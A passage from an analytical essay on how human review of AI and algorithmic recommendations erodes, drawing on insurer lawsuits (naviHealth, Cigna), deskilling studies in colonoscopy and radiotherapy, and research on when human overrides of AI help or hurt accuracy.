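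Let *a* be the share of doubtful recommendations that her colleagues accept, and suppose the blame for a wrong choice is proportional to the share of colleagues who choose the opposite, so that *A* = 20(1 − *a*) and *R* = 20*a*. With *c* = 1, the threshold becomes *a* + 0.05. It is 0.55 if colleagues accept half of the doubtful recommendations and 0.85 if they accept 80%, as in the two cases above.

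Suppose also that the AI's chance of being wrong is spread evenly across doubtful files, so that it is 10% as often as it is 90%. Reviewers who override only when that chance is above a threshold of 0.55 then accept 55% of the files. That raises the threshold to 0.60, so they accept 60% in the next round, and after ten rounds they override nothing, even though the AI has not improved and no one has told them to defer to it.

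The acceptance rate rises entirely because overriding a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Without that extra effort, the rate would stay at its current level, even if a busy month had pushed it to 80%. A temporary rush could therefore still create a lasting norm.

Blame that doesn't depend on colleagues can stop acceptance from rising. If an auditor or a court adds a fixed penalty *B* for accepting a wrong recommendation, acceptance settles at *c*/*B*, where *c* is the effort of an override. When *c* is 1 and *B* is 2, reviewers accept half of the doubtful files. If *B* is no larger than *c*, the penalty doesn't stop the rise at all. A reviewer's own conscience could work like a fixed penalty, even if nobody else learned of the mistake.

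### The naviHealth target

US health insurers are the closest real counterpart to the claims reviewer. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older and disabled Americans. Its nH Predict software compares each patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient will need. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's estimates, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the industry, but the target comes from internal documents that the health news outlet STAT described, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* also reports.

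One percent of a 16.6-day estimate is about four hours. If naviHealth applied the target to averages rather than to each stay, employees had slightly more leeway, because other patients' early departures could offset one patient's extra week.

An employee who lets a patient stay well past the estimate is in effect overriding it, and a target of this kind penalizes her even if she is right. The target therefore discourages overrides in the same way that extra effort does. With *A* and *R* at 10 and *c* at 1, a penalty of 5 on every override raises the threshold for overriding from 0.55 to 0.80, and a penalty of 9 or more stops overrides.

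STAT (2023) obtained internal messages showing that some employees raised alarms in 2021 because their superiors had rejected their attempts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients still needed daily infusions for infections. The employees had judged for themselves that the algorithm's estimate was wrong, so automation bias does not explain these cases.

UnitedHealth disputes that the nH Predict software denies anyone care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only the medical directors, about 122 physicians, can deny it. According to the company, the medical directors assess each patient under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software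 to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to check whether the patient still qualifies for care.

This account mostly describes formal authority, and it could be accurate even if the software strongly influenced the outcome. An estimate that influences when a coordinator reviews coverage again also affects when a case can reach a physician. A coordinator with a target to meet has a reason to refer a doubtful case instead of approving more days. Ross and Herman, who investigated naviHealth for STAT, describe a case in which a medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer qualified. The payment denial followed two days later. Her insurer was a different company, and one case cannot show how physicians usually decided, but it casts some doubt on the statement that they do not rely on the estimate.

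A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). NaviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Potter identifies this allegation as the source of critics' frequent claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The error rate among all denials was probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. For the reviewers, the low appeal rate may matter more, because they would almost never face an appeal over a wrong denial.

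Patients and their families brought that lawsuit in November 2023. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken a contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they say they overpaid for their insurance as a result, treating human review as part of what customers had bought. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which could show how much pressure the target put on them. The court postponed ruling on whether nH Predict was used to decide coverage. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class-action status and set an approximate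 trial-ready date of December 6, 2027.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, another large insurer, reduced review much further. Its PxDx system is a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for each diagnosis. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that a computer flagged claims that did not match the list, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, the same claims would have taken 20,000 hours, which is more than 60 doctors working full time for both months.

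Cigna had a financial reason to keep review so short. In 2014, when it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which takes up a nurse's and a doctor's time, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, the new denials would save money only if doctors spent very little time on each one.

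Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed one after Cigna called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Van Terheyden won only when an outside doctor examined his records, seven months after the test.

Cigna told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It called the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect" but declined to give details.

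In the PxDx lawsuit, too, the court has not decided the central facts. In spring 2025, a federal judge in California allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, to proceed (*Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, Courthouse News, 2025). The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs revise them (*Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). Three plaintiffs also failed to establish that they could sue over PxDx, after Cigna argued that the system had not processed their claims (*California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, InsuranceNewsNet). By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the two sides'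 proposed timetable, Cigna would answer the request for class-action status by January 11, 2027 (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

### A doctor who reviewed too slowly

Another group of reviews at Cigna more closely resembles the claims reviewer's job, although the recommendations came from nurses rather than AI. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day, a physician, decided cases that nurses had recommended denying or were unsure about. Day read medical studies and patients' records before deciding. In one case, a nurse had recommended denying an ultrasound of the neck, but the patient had a hip injury.

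Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a monthly spreadsheet that compared how many cases each had handled. In early 2022, the spreadsheet listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Day, one of the doctors, was slower than most of her colleagues, and in October 2020 Cigna told her to raise her productivity score to at least 70% or risk losing her job.

Cigna would not explain how it calculated the score, but Rucker and Armstrong found a formula that reproduced it for 87% of the doctors. The formula multiplies the number of cases by their handle times and divides by the hours worked. By this formula, a doctor whose cases all had a four-minute handle time would need to finish 84 in an eight-hour day to score 70%, or one every 5.7 minutes. Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate.

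Everyone on the team could see who was slow, but they had no way to see whose decisions were wrong. Day says she asked how often appeals reversed the doctors' decisions, and nobody would tell her. The effort of overriding a recommendation showed up on the spreadsheet every month, while blame for accepting a bad one depended on information the doctors never received.

The nurses also drafted the wording of the denial, so a doctor who agreed could paste it in and move on. Cigna objects that approving every request would be faster, since a denial requires a letter and a closer look at the records. If so, time pressure would push doctors to override the nurses. A second former Cigna doctor agreed with Day and said the nurses' wording made a denial much quicker than an approval. Comparing how often fast and slow doctors rejected the nurses' recommendations would help settle the disagreement, but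 neither Cigna nor the reporters published those figures.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee. It said that it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp recommendations, that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that pay does not depend on denials or handle times. But Day's manager had written in 2019 that transaction volume was a factor in raises and bonuses.

### What managers ordered and what drifted

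Most of the pressure in these cases came from management. Managers set the 1% target at naviHealth, designed PxDx and sent it to Cigna's lawyers for approval, and put Day on a performance plan. PxDx was more than a decade old and applied fixed rules, so it is poor evidence about how people come to accept an AI's judgement. The complaints at naviHealth suggest that some staff resented the instruction and had not come to share it as a norm.

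The clearest sign of drift at Cigna is a habit that Day and another former doctor described. They said doctors accepted a nurse's denial and went on to the next case, which people there called "click and close". Cigna said it did not know the term and would not tolerate the behaviour.

The handle times may also have fallen over time. Cigna described them as the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood them as the most they should take. If both are right, the result would be an expectation ratchet. Suppose half the doctors take three minutes and the other half take five, for an average of four. If the slower half speed up to four minutes to stay within the limit, the average falls to 3.5, so they speed up again. Eventually everyone takes about three minutes, even though no manager asked for it. Rucker and Armstrong examined spreadsheets from only two months, so it is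 unknown whether Cigna's averages fell this way.

### How mock jurors assign blame

Doctors also face legal blame, and experiments on that blame come closer to measuring *A* and *R*. In US malpractice cases, other doctors' usual practice often helps determine whether a decision was negligent. If most doctors came to follow AI advice, rejecting it could become legally riskier.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each participant read one of four versions, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors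 who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Following the AI can reduce a doctor's legal risk, but the benefit depends on what the AI recommends.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested the asymmetry more directly. It gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and the patient had sued. In some versions an AI system had also missed the abnormality, while in others the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

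| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI system clearly made the radiologist look worse. Agreeing with a mistaken one did not protect the radiologist significantly more than using no AI. If these percentages stand in for *R* and *A*, and overriding takes no effort, the threshold is 0.59 for the brain bleed and 0.55 for the cancer. There is still an asymmetry, but it is much smaller than in the invented office where the threshold reached 0.85.

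Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI raised false alarms. When the radiologist had disagreed with the AI about a brain bleed, this information lowered the share of participants siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%. The effect was weaker for cancer. This suggests that *R* depends partly on whether the people assigning blame know how often the AI is wrong. But both experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Neither tested whether blame shifts as accepting AI advice becomes more common.

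### When people keep overriding

People in some jobs rarely depart from an algorithm's output. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, found that police officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases (Eticas, 2022). *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun et al., 2022) found that warehouse workers at Alibaba departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages.

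But doctors often override automatic warnings about prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Dismissing a warning usually takes a click, while heeding it may mean choosing another drug, so here accepting the advice takes more effort than overriding it. Similarly, Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than commands. Overriding is therefore not unusual in itself, and its frequency probably depends a good deal on how much effort it takes. But these tasks are too different for their override rates to show how much of the variation is due to effort and how much to the quality of the advice.

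*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software helped staff decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information about the families, which would have helped them recognise a wrong score. They may also have feared being blamed for ignoring a child in danger, which would have given them an unusually strong reason not to accept a score they doubted.

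*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no automation bias in two Dutch experiments that compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They ran that experiment shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made officials unusually wary. The result fits the idea that *A* can rise as well as fall, since officials had just seen how much harm accepting a wrong recommendation could do.

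The most direct counterexample to a self-reinforcing norm comes from Virginia, where judges received scores predicting whether people convicted of felonies would reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences but that judges appeared to use them less over time. Judges also continued to show leniency to young defendants, whom the system rated as high risk. They may have accepted the prediction and still thought that a young person deserved a shorter sentence. The threshold does not account for this reason for overriding, because it concerns only whether the AI is wrong. Judges are also freer than Day was to act on such a reason, since no manager can put them on a performance plan for it.

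## How lost skills, smaller staffs and shorter deadlines make the change hard to reverse

Suppose an audit finds that reviewers at the insurance company have been approving bad recommendations, and managers want everyone to read files closely again. Reviewers who have spent two years agreeing with an AI system may no longer know how to judge a difficult claim. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group didn't have this problem, because they could take an evening off from email without forgetting how to do their jobs. By then the insurance company may also have too few reviewers to read every file closely, and its customers may rely on getting an answer the same day.

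### Skills that need practice

The worry about lost skills long predates today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. These operators get little practice, yet abnormal conditions demand more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by acting and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant could rely on what they had learned from running it by hand, but later generations would lack that experience. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

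A claims reviewer who approves a file in two minutes gets neither practice nor feedback, since she rarely hears whether the decision was right. Her skills may also be the kind that fade easily. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite research showing that unused cognitive skills decay faster than physical ones. They also cite a study in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires.

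Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier research and does not test its claims. It also includes a small counterexample, a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual control. Some people will keep in practice without being told to, if their workload lets them.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that using AI weakens people's unaided performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on.

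The study covers 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they performed without AI, or 22.4%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

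The comparison over time was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons the researchers did not record. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. A change in the patients would explain both this low rate and the fall in detection without AI. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking, so faster examinations could explain some of the fall.

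If the fall was real, it may not have been a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues write that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this point to argue against other causes of change over the period, but it also counts against the idea that AI eroded the doctors' skills. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognize an adenoma. More plausibly, they paid less attention on days without AI, and the researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused.

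In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" instead. Doctors who expect the AI to point out growths might put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing the whole bowel lining. This would become unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the ability to work without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

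### Whether detection recovers

The change is harder to reverse if doctors have lost skill than if they have only become inattentive. An inattentive doctor can recover as soon as she knows that no AI will help her, but one who has lost the skill has to relearn it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing recovery. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% after they lost it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment for differences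 between patients. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided performance was measured, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone.

This is the best evidence so far that people can regain their earlier performance, but it has two weaknesses. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. And, within the margin of error, their rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one.

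An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another study, which followed one centre for three years and also found no decline in performance in examinations done without AI. However, the research team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence a "contested first signal", which seems about right.

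All these doctors still performed every examination themselves and looked at the same images. A claims reviewer who approves files without reading them gets far less practice, so her skills could fade even if the doctors' skills did not.

### Cancer specialists and "intuition rust"

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year studying cancer specialists whose work had moved closer to approving AI output. Their North American hospital system had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants were 15 doctors, 12 physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who design the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and watched participants think aloud as they worked in 52 sessions.

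Planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. One dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning without AI.

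The researchers did not test anyone's skill before the AI arrived. In what they describe as an informal exercise, they asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without it, and reported that this took longer than it used to. Participants had also discussed the loss of skills in workshops, which could have led them to notice or exaggerate it. The study is therefore better evidence of changed behaviour than of lost ability. The changed behaviour may also have been partly sensible, since no errors occurred in the early months and some experienced doctors still ignored the AI's plan in unusual cases.

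### Accountants who lost their software

A Finnish company is a clearer example of lost skill, although its software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense. For more than a decade, the company's accountants had used a program that automated the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. In 2015, management decided to replace it with a general accounting system that left most of these calculations to people. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) found that employees had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex procedures. They thought mistakes were likely.

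*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) concludes from the same case that the company as a whole could no longer carry out the process without the program. It adds that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is running. This would explain why management removed the program without preparing for the consequences.

The evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the first 13 people interviewed at the company worked directly on fixed assets. Some of the accountants' difficulty came from having more manual work, which would have been a burden even with perfect skills. Still, they could not do a task their employer expected of them, and no study of colonoscopy or radiotherapy has shown this among clinicians. The case also suggests that the change can be reversed, since the company gave up the automation and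 its employees began relearning the work.

New reviewers may never have learned to judge claims without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assistant group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill reviewers need most. One short task can't show what people would learn over a year, but the result fits Bainbridge's concern about later generations.

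Mitchell and colleagues describe another way weak review could perpetuate itself. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, so careless approvals could train a later version to repeat the mistakes that reviewers missed. An insurer that trained its system on reviewers' decisions would then have worse recommendations as well as less capable reviewers.

The difference from email is therefore only partly demonstrated. The accountants' case shows that people can lose a skill when software does the whole task for years. Reviewers may also lose their judgement by approving AI recommendations too quickly, but this is still conjecture, and the claim that they could not regain it is even more speculative. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model, describes "irreversible dependency" on AI and uses the Polish colonoscopy results as one of four cases to estimate how fast people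 forget. But the Polish study never measured whether the doctors recovered, so its results cannot show that a loss is permanent. US regulators seem to expect recovery in at least one demanding job. Gan and Gan note that a nuclear reactor operator who has worked too few shifts can resume normal duties after 40 hours under supervision.

### Too few people to check

An organisation can also lose skills when the people who have them leave. If ten reviewers can approve as many files as a hundred used to, the organisation has an obvious reason to cut posts or leave them empty when people resign.

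Gan and Gan's economic model explains why even a careful employer might do this. An organisation has an automated checker and human experts, and both help it find errors. If *K* is the experts' skill, *G* is the quality of the checker and *m* is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, the model assumes that

$$\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial K\,\partial G} > 0$$

Extra skill prevents fewer errors when the checker is better. Since practice and training cost money, the organisation knowingly buys less of them as the checker improves, even if it isn't complacent.

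In the paper's numerical example, an organisation with the weakest checker finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation no longer pays for any routine practice. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from any real workplace. The loss is also temporary in the model. The organisation starts rebuilding skills immediately, and the gap between the two cases shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods.

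An organization could respond faster by making its experts more suspicious. If they wrongly flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, their detection rate at the moment of failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6% with no additional skill. An insurer would then question many more correct recommendations and would need enough reviewers to handle them.

Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in reserve if retraining takes time. Suppose it loses 10% of its skill each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To stay at the required level *K*\* until then, it has to start with

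$$K_0 = \frac{K^*}{0.9^3} \approx 1.37\,K^*$$

An insurer that needs the equivalent of ten fully skilled reviewers would have to start with almost 14. If it has only ten when the problem appears, retraining them will not protect customers whose claims arrive before the retraining is finished.

Hiring takes longer still if only experienced reviewers can train new ones. Suppose the insurer once had 100 reviewers, each closing 20 files a day, and now has ten who each close 200. If every trained reviewer can teach two newcomers at once and training takes six months, the company would have 30 trained reviewers after six months and 90 after a year, and would need 18 months to get back to 100. If it had kept 40 reviewers, it would need only six months. The ten who remain would also have to teach while still reviewing files.

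A company that cut its reviewers could later refill the posts, but it would regain its earlier judgement only if the new staff caught as many errors as the old ones had. Academic conferences provide a rough comparison. Gan and Gan report that submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, helped by a new rule on reciprocal reviewing, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 31.9%. Submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. This suggests that an organisation can find many more reviewers within a year and still have too few people to weigh their reviews.

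### Customers who plan around the faster pace

People outside the company may also resist a return to slower review. At the hospital that Ehsan and colleagues studied, faster planning let more patients receive treatment. One dosimetrist said that without the AI she would struggle to keep up with the caseload. When someone at a workshop proposed time for manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The objection was reasonable, because slower planning could make cancer patients wait longer.

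The accountants' difficulties at the Finnish company also affected its clients, who had major problems once the automated service was gone, according to Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*. This suggests that clients had come to depend on the speed or accuracy of the automated work, though the report does not establish which.

Suppose ten reviewers at the insurance company now receive 2,000 files a day between them, and managers start requiring each reviewer to read ten files closely every day. As calculated earlier, each reviewer can then close 126 files a day, so the team closes 1,260 and leaves 740. After 20 working days the backlog is 14,800 files, and a customer who files a claim then will wait almost 12 working days for a decision. Customers who used to get an answer on the same day would probably complain well before that.

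Other firms could come to depend on the faster pace, making it still harder to give up. If a garage knows that the insurer approves repairs within hours, it can book its mechanics for the next morning and keep less space for waiting cars. It might also ask for a guaranteed response time in its contract. If the insurer agreed, it could not slow down without the garage's consent. By contrast, headquarters at the Chinese medical-device company could lower its target for AI queries more easily because no customer depended on them.

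This account of customers and partner firms is mostly conjecture, and it probably applies to some decisions much more than to others. Customers want to be paid quickly, but few would object if an insurer took longer before refusing a claim. If the AI recommends refusing 200 of the 2,000 daily claims, the ten reviewers could read all 200 at the old pace of 20 files each, and the company could pay the rest at once. Customers whose claims the AI recommended paying would wait no longer than before, although the reviewers would no longer catch claims that the company should not have paid. The reviewers would also still need the skill to tell a bad refusal from a good one.

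## Whether less human review is a loss

If the insurance company's AI judges claims better than its reviewers do, going back to close review could leave customers worse off, because reviewers can overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

Suppose the AI is right about 95% of claims. In 200 files it makes ten mistakes, and a reviewer with time to read every file corrects five. She also overrides some of the 190 correct recommendations, perhaps because a receipt looks odd or a customer's letter moves her. If she wrongly overrides five of the 190, or about 2.6%, she adds as many errors as she removes, and the company has paid for ten days of careful reading without improving accuracy. If she wrongly overrides 5% of them, the share of right decisions falls from 95% to just under 93%.

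More generally, suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and she corrects a share *c* of its errors. Her review does net harm once she overturns more than a share *w* of its correct recommendations, where

$$w = \frac{c(1-a)}{a}$$

If she always corrects half of the errors, her margin shrinks quickly as the AI improves.

| How often the AI is right | Wrongful overrides at which review stops helping |
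|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% of correct cases |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 5% of an AI's correct recommendations can improve its decisions when it is right 80% of the time but make them worse once it is right 95% of the time, even if she works exactly as before. Her overrides help overall only if more than half of them are right. An office could check this by asking an independent expert to decide a sample of the overridden files afresh.

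The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that she reads only refusals, 95% of which are right, and that wrongly refusing a claim does three times as much harm as wrongly paying one. She could overturn up to 7.9% of the correct refusals before her review did more harm than good. An accurate AI is therefore a better reason to stop reviewing payments than to stop reviewing refusals.

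### When people have the last word

In experiments, people often override AI too much or in the wrong places. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse by 0.23 than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the claims reviewer does.

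The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations, but when the person was better, the team outperformed the person by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI's help, still less than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%.

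Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, giving the claims reviewer more time won't by itself make her overrides useful. A company that gave her 20 minutes per file after two years of quick approvals might at first get more bad overrides if her skill had faded.

The same three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, and its results show much the same pattern. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a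 task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

Most of these results come from low-stakes experiments. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. They estimated that overrides raised the rate of misconduct, such as missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did worse than chance.

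The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They could not have been identified by their experience or how often they overrode it, since both were about the same as their colleagues'. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. If a court abolished overrides, it would lose the better decisions these judges make, but on these figures, protecting every judge's discretion equally would lead to more misconduct and probably more bias.

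The losses can be larger when people are bad at the task. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the output of a lie-detection model that was 90% accurate made the right final decision only 76% of the time. They must have overturned at least about 15% of the model's right answers, well above the 5.6% in the table. As the title indicates, they were reluctant to accept that someone was lying. A claims reviewer might hesitate in the same way before accusing a customer of fraud. That would make her less accurate, though some customers might benefit.

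### Diagnosis by AI

Medicine provides some of the strongest evidence that an AI can outperform the people who would check it. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks about a patient's history, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Reuters, published by KSL, 2026) describes the system as simulating a panel of experts working on the case together.

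The researchers tested the system on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

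The physicians worked without the AI, so the study did not measure what happens when a doctor reviews its diagnosis, but the scores allow a rough estimate. Suppose a doctor is as likely to be right about the cases the AI gets wrong as about the rest. Only the doctor would be right in 6% of the hard cases (0.17 × 0.36), and only the AI in 53% (0.83 × 0.64). When exactly one of them was right, it would therefore be the AI about nine times out of ten on the hard cases and about eight times out of ten on the emergency cases. A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would do a great deal of harm, and would need a very good reason to override it even once.

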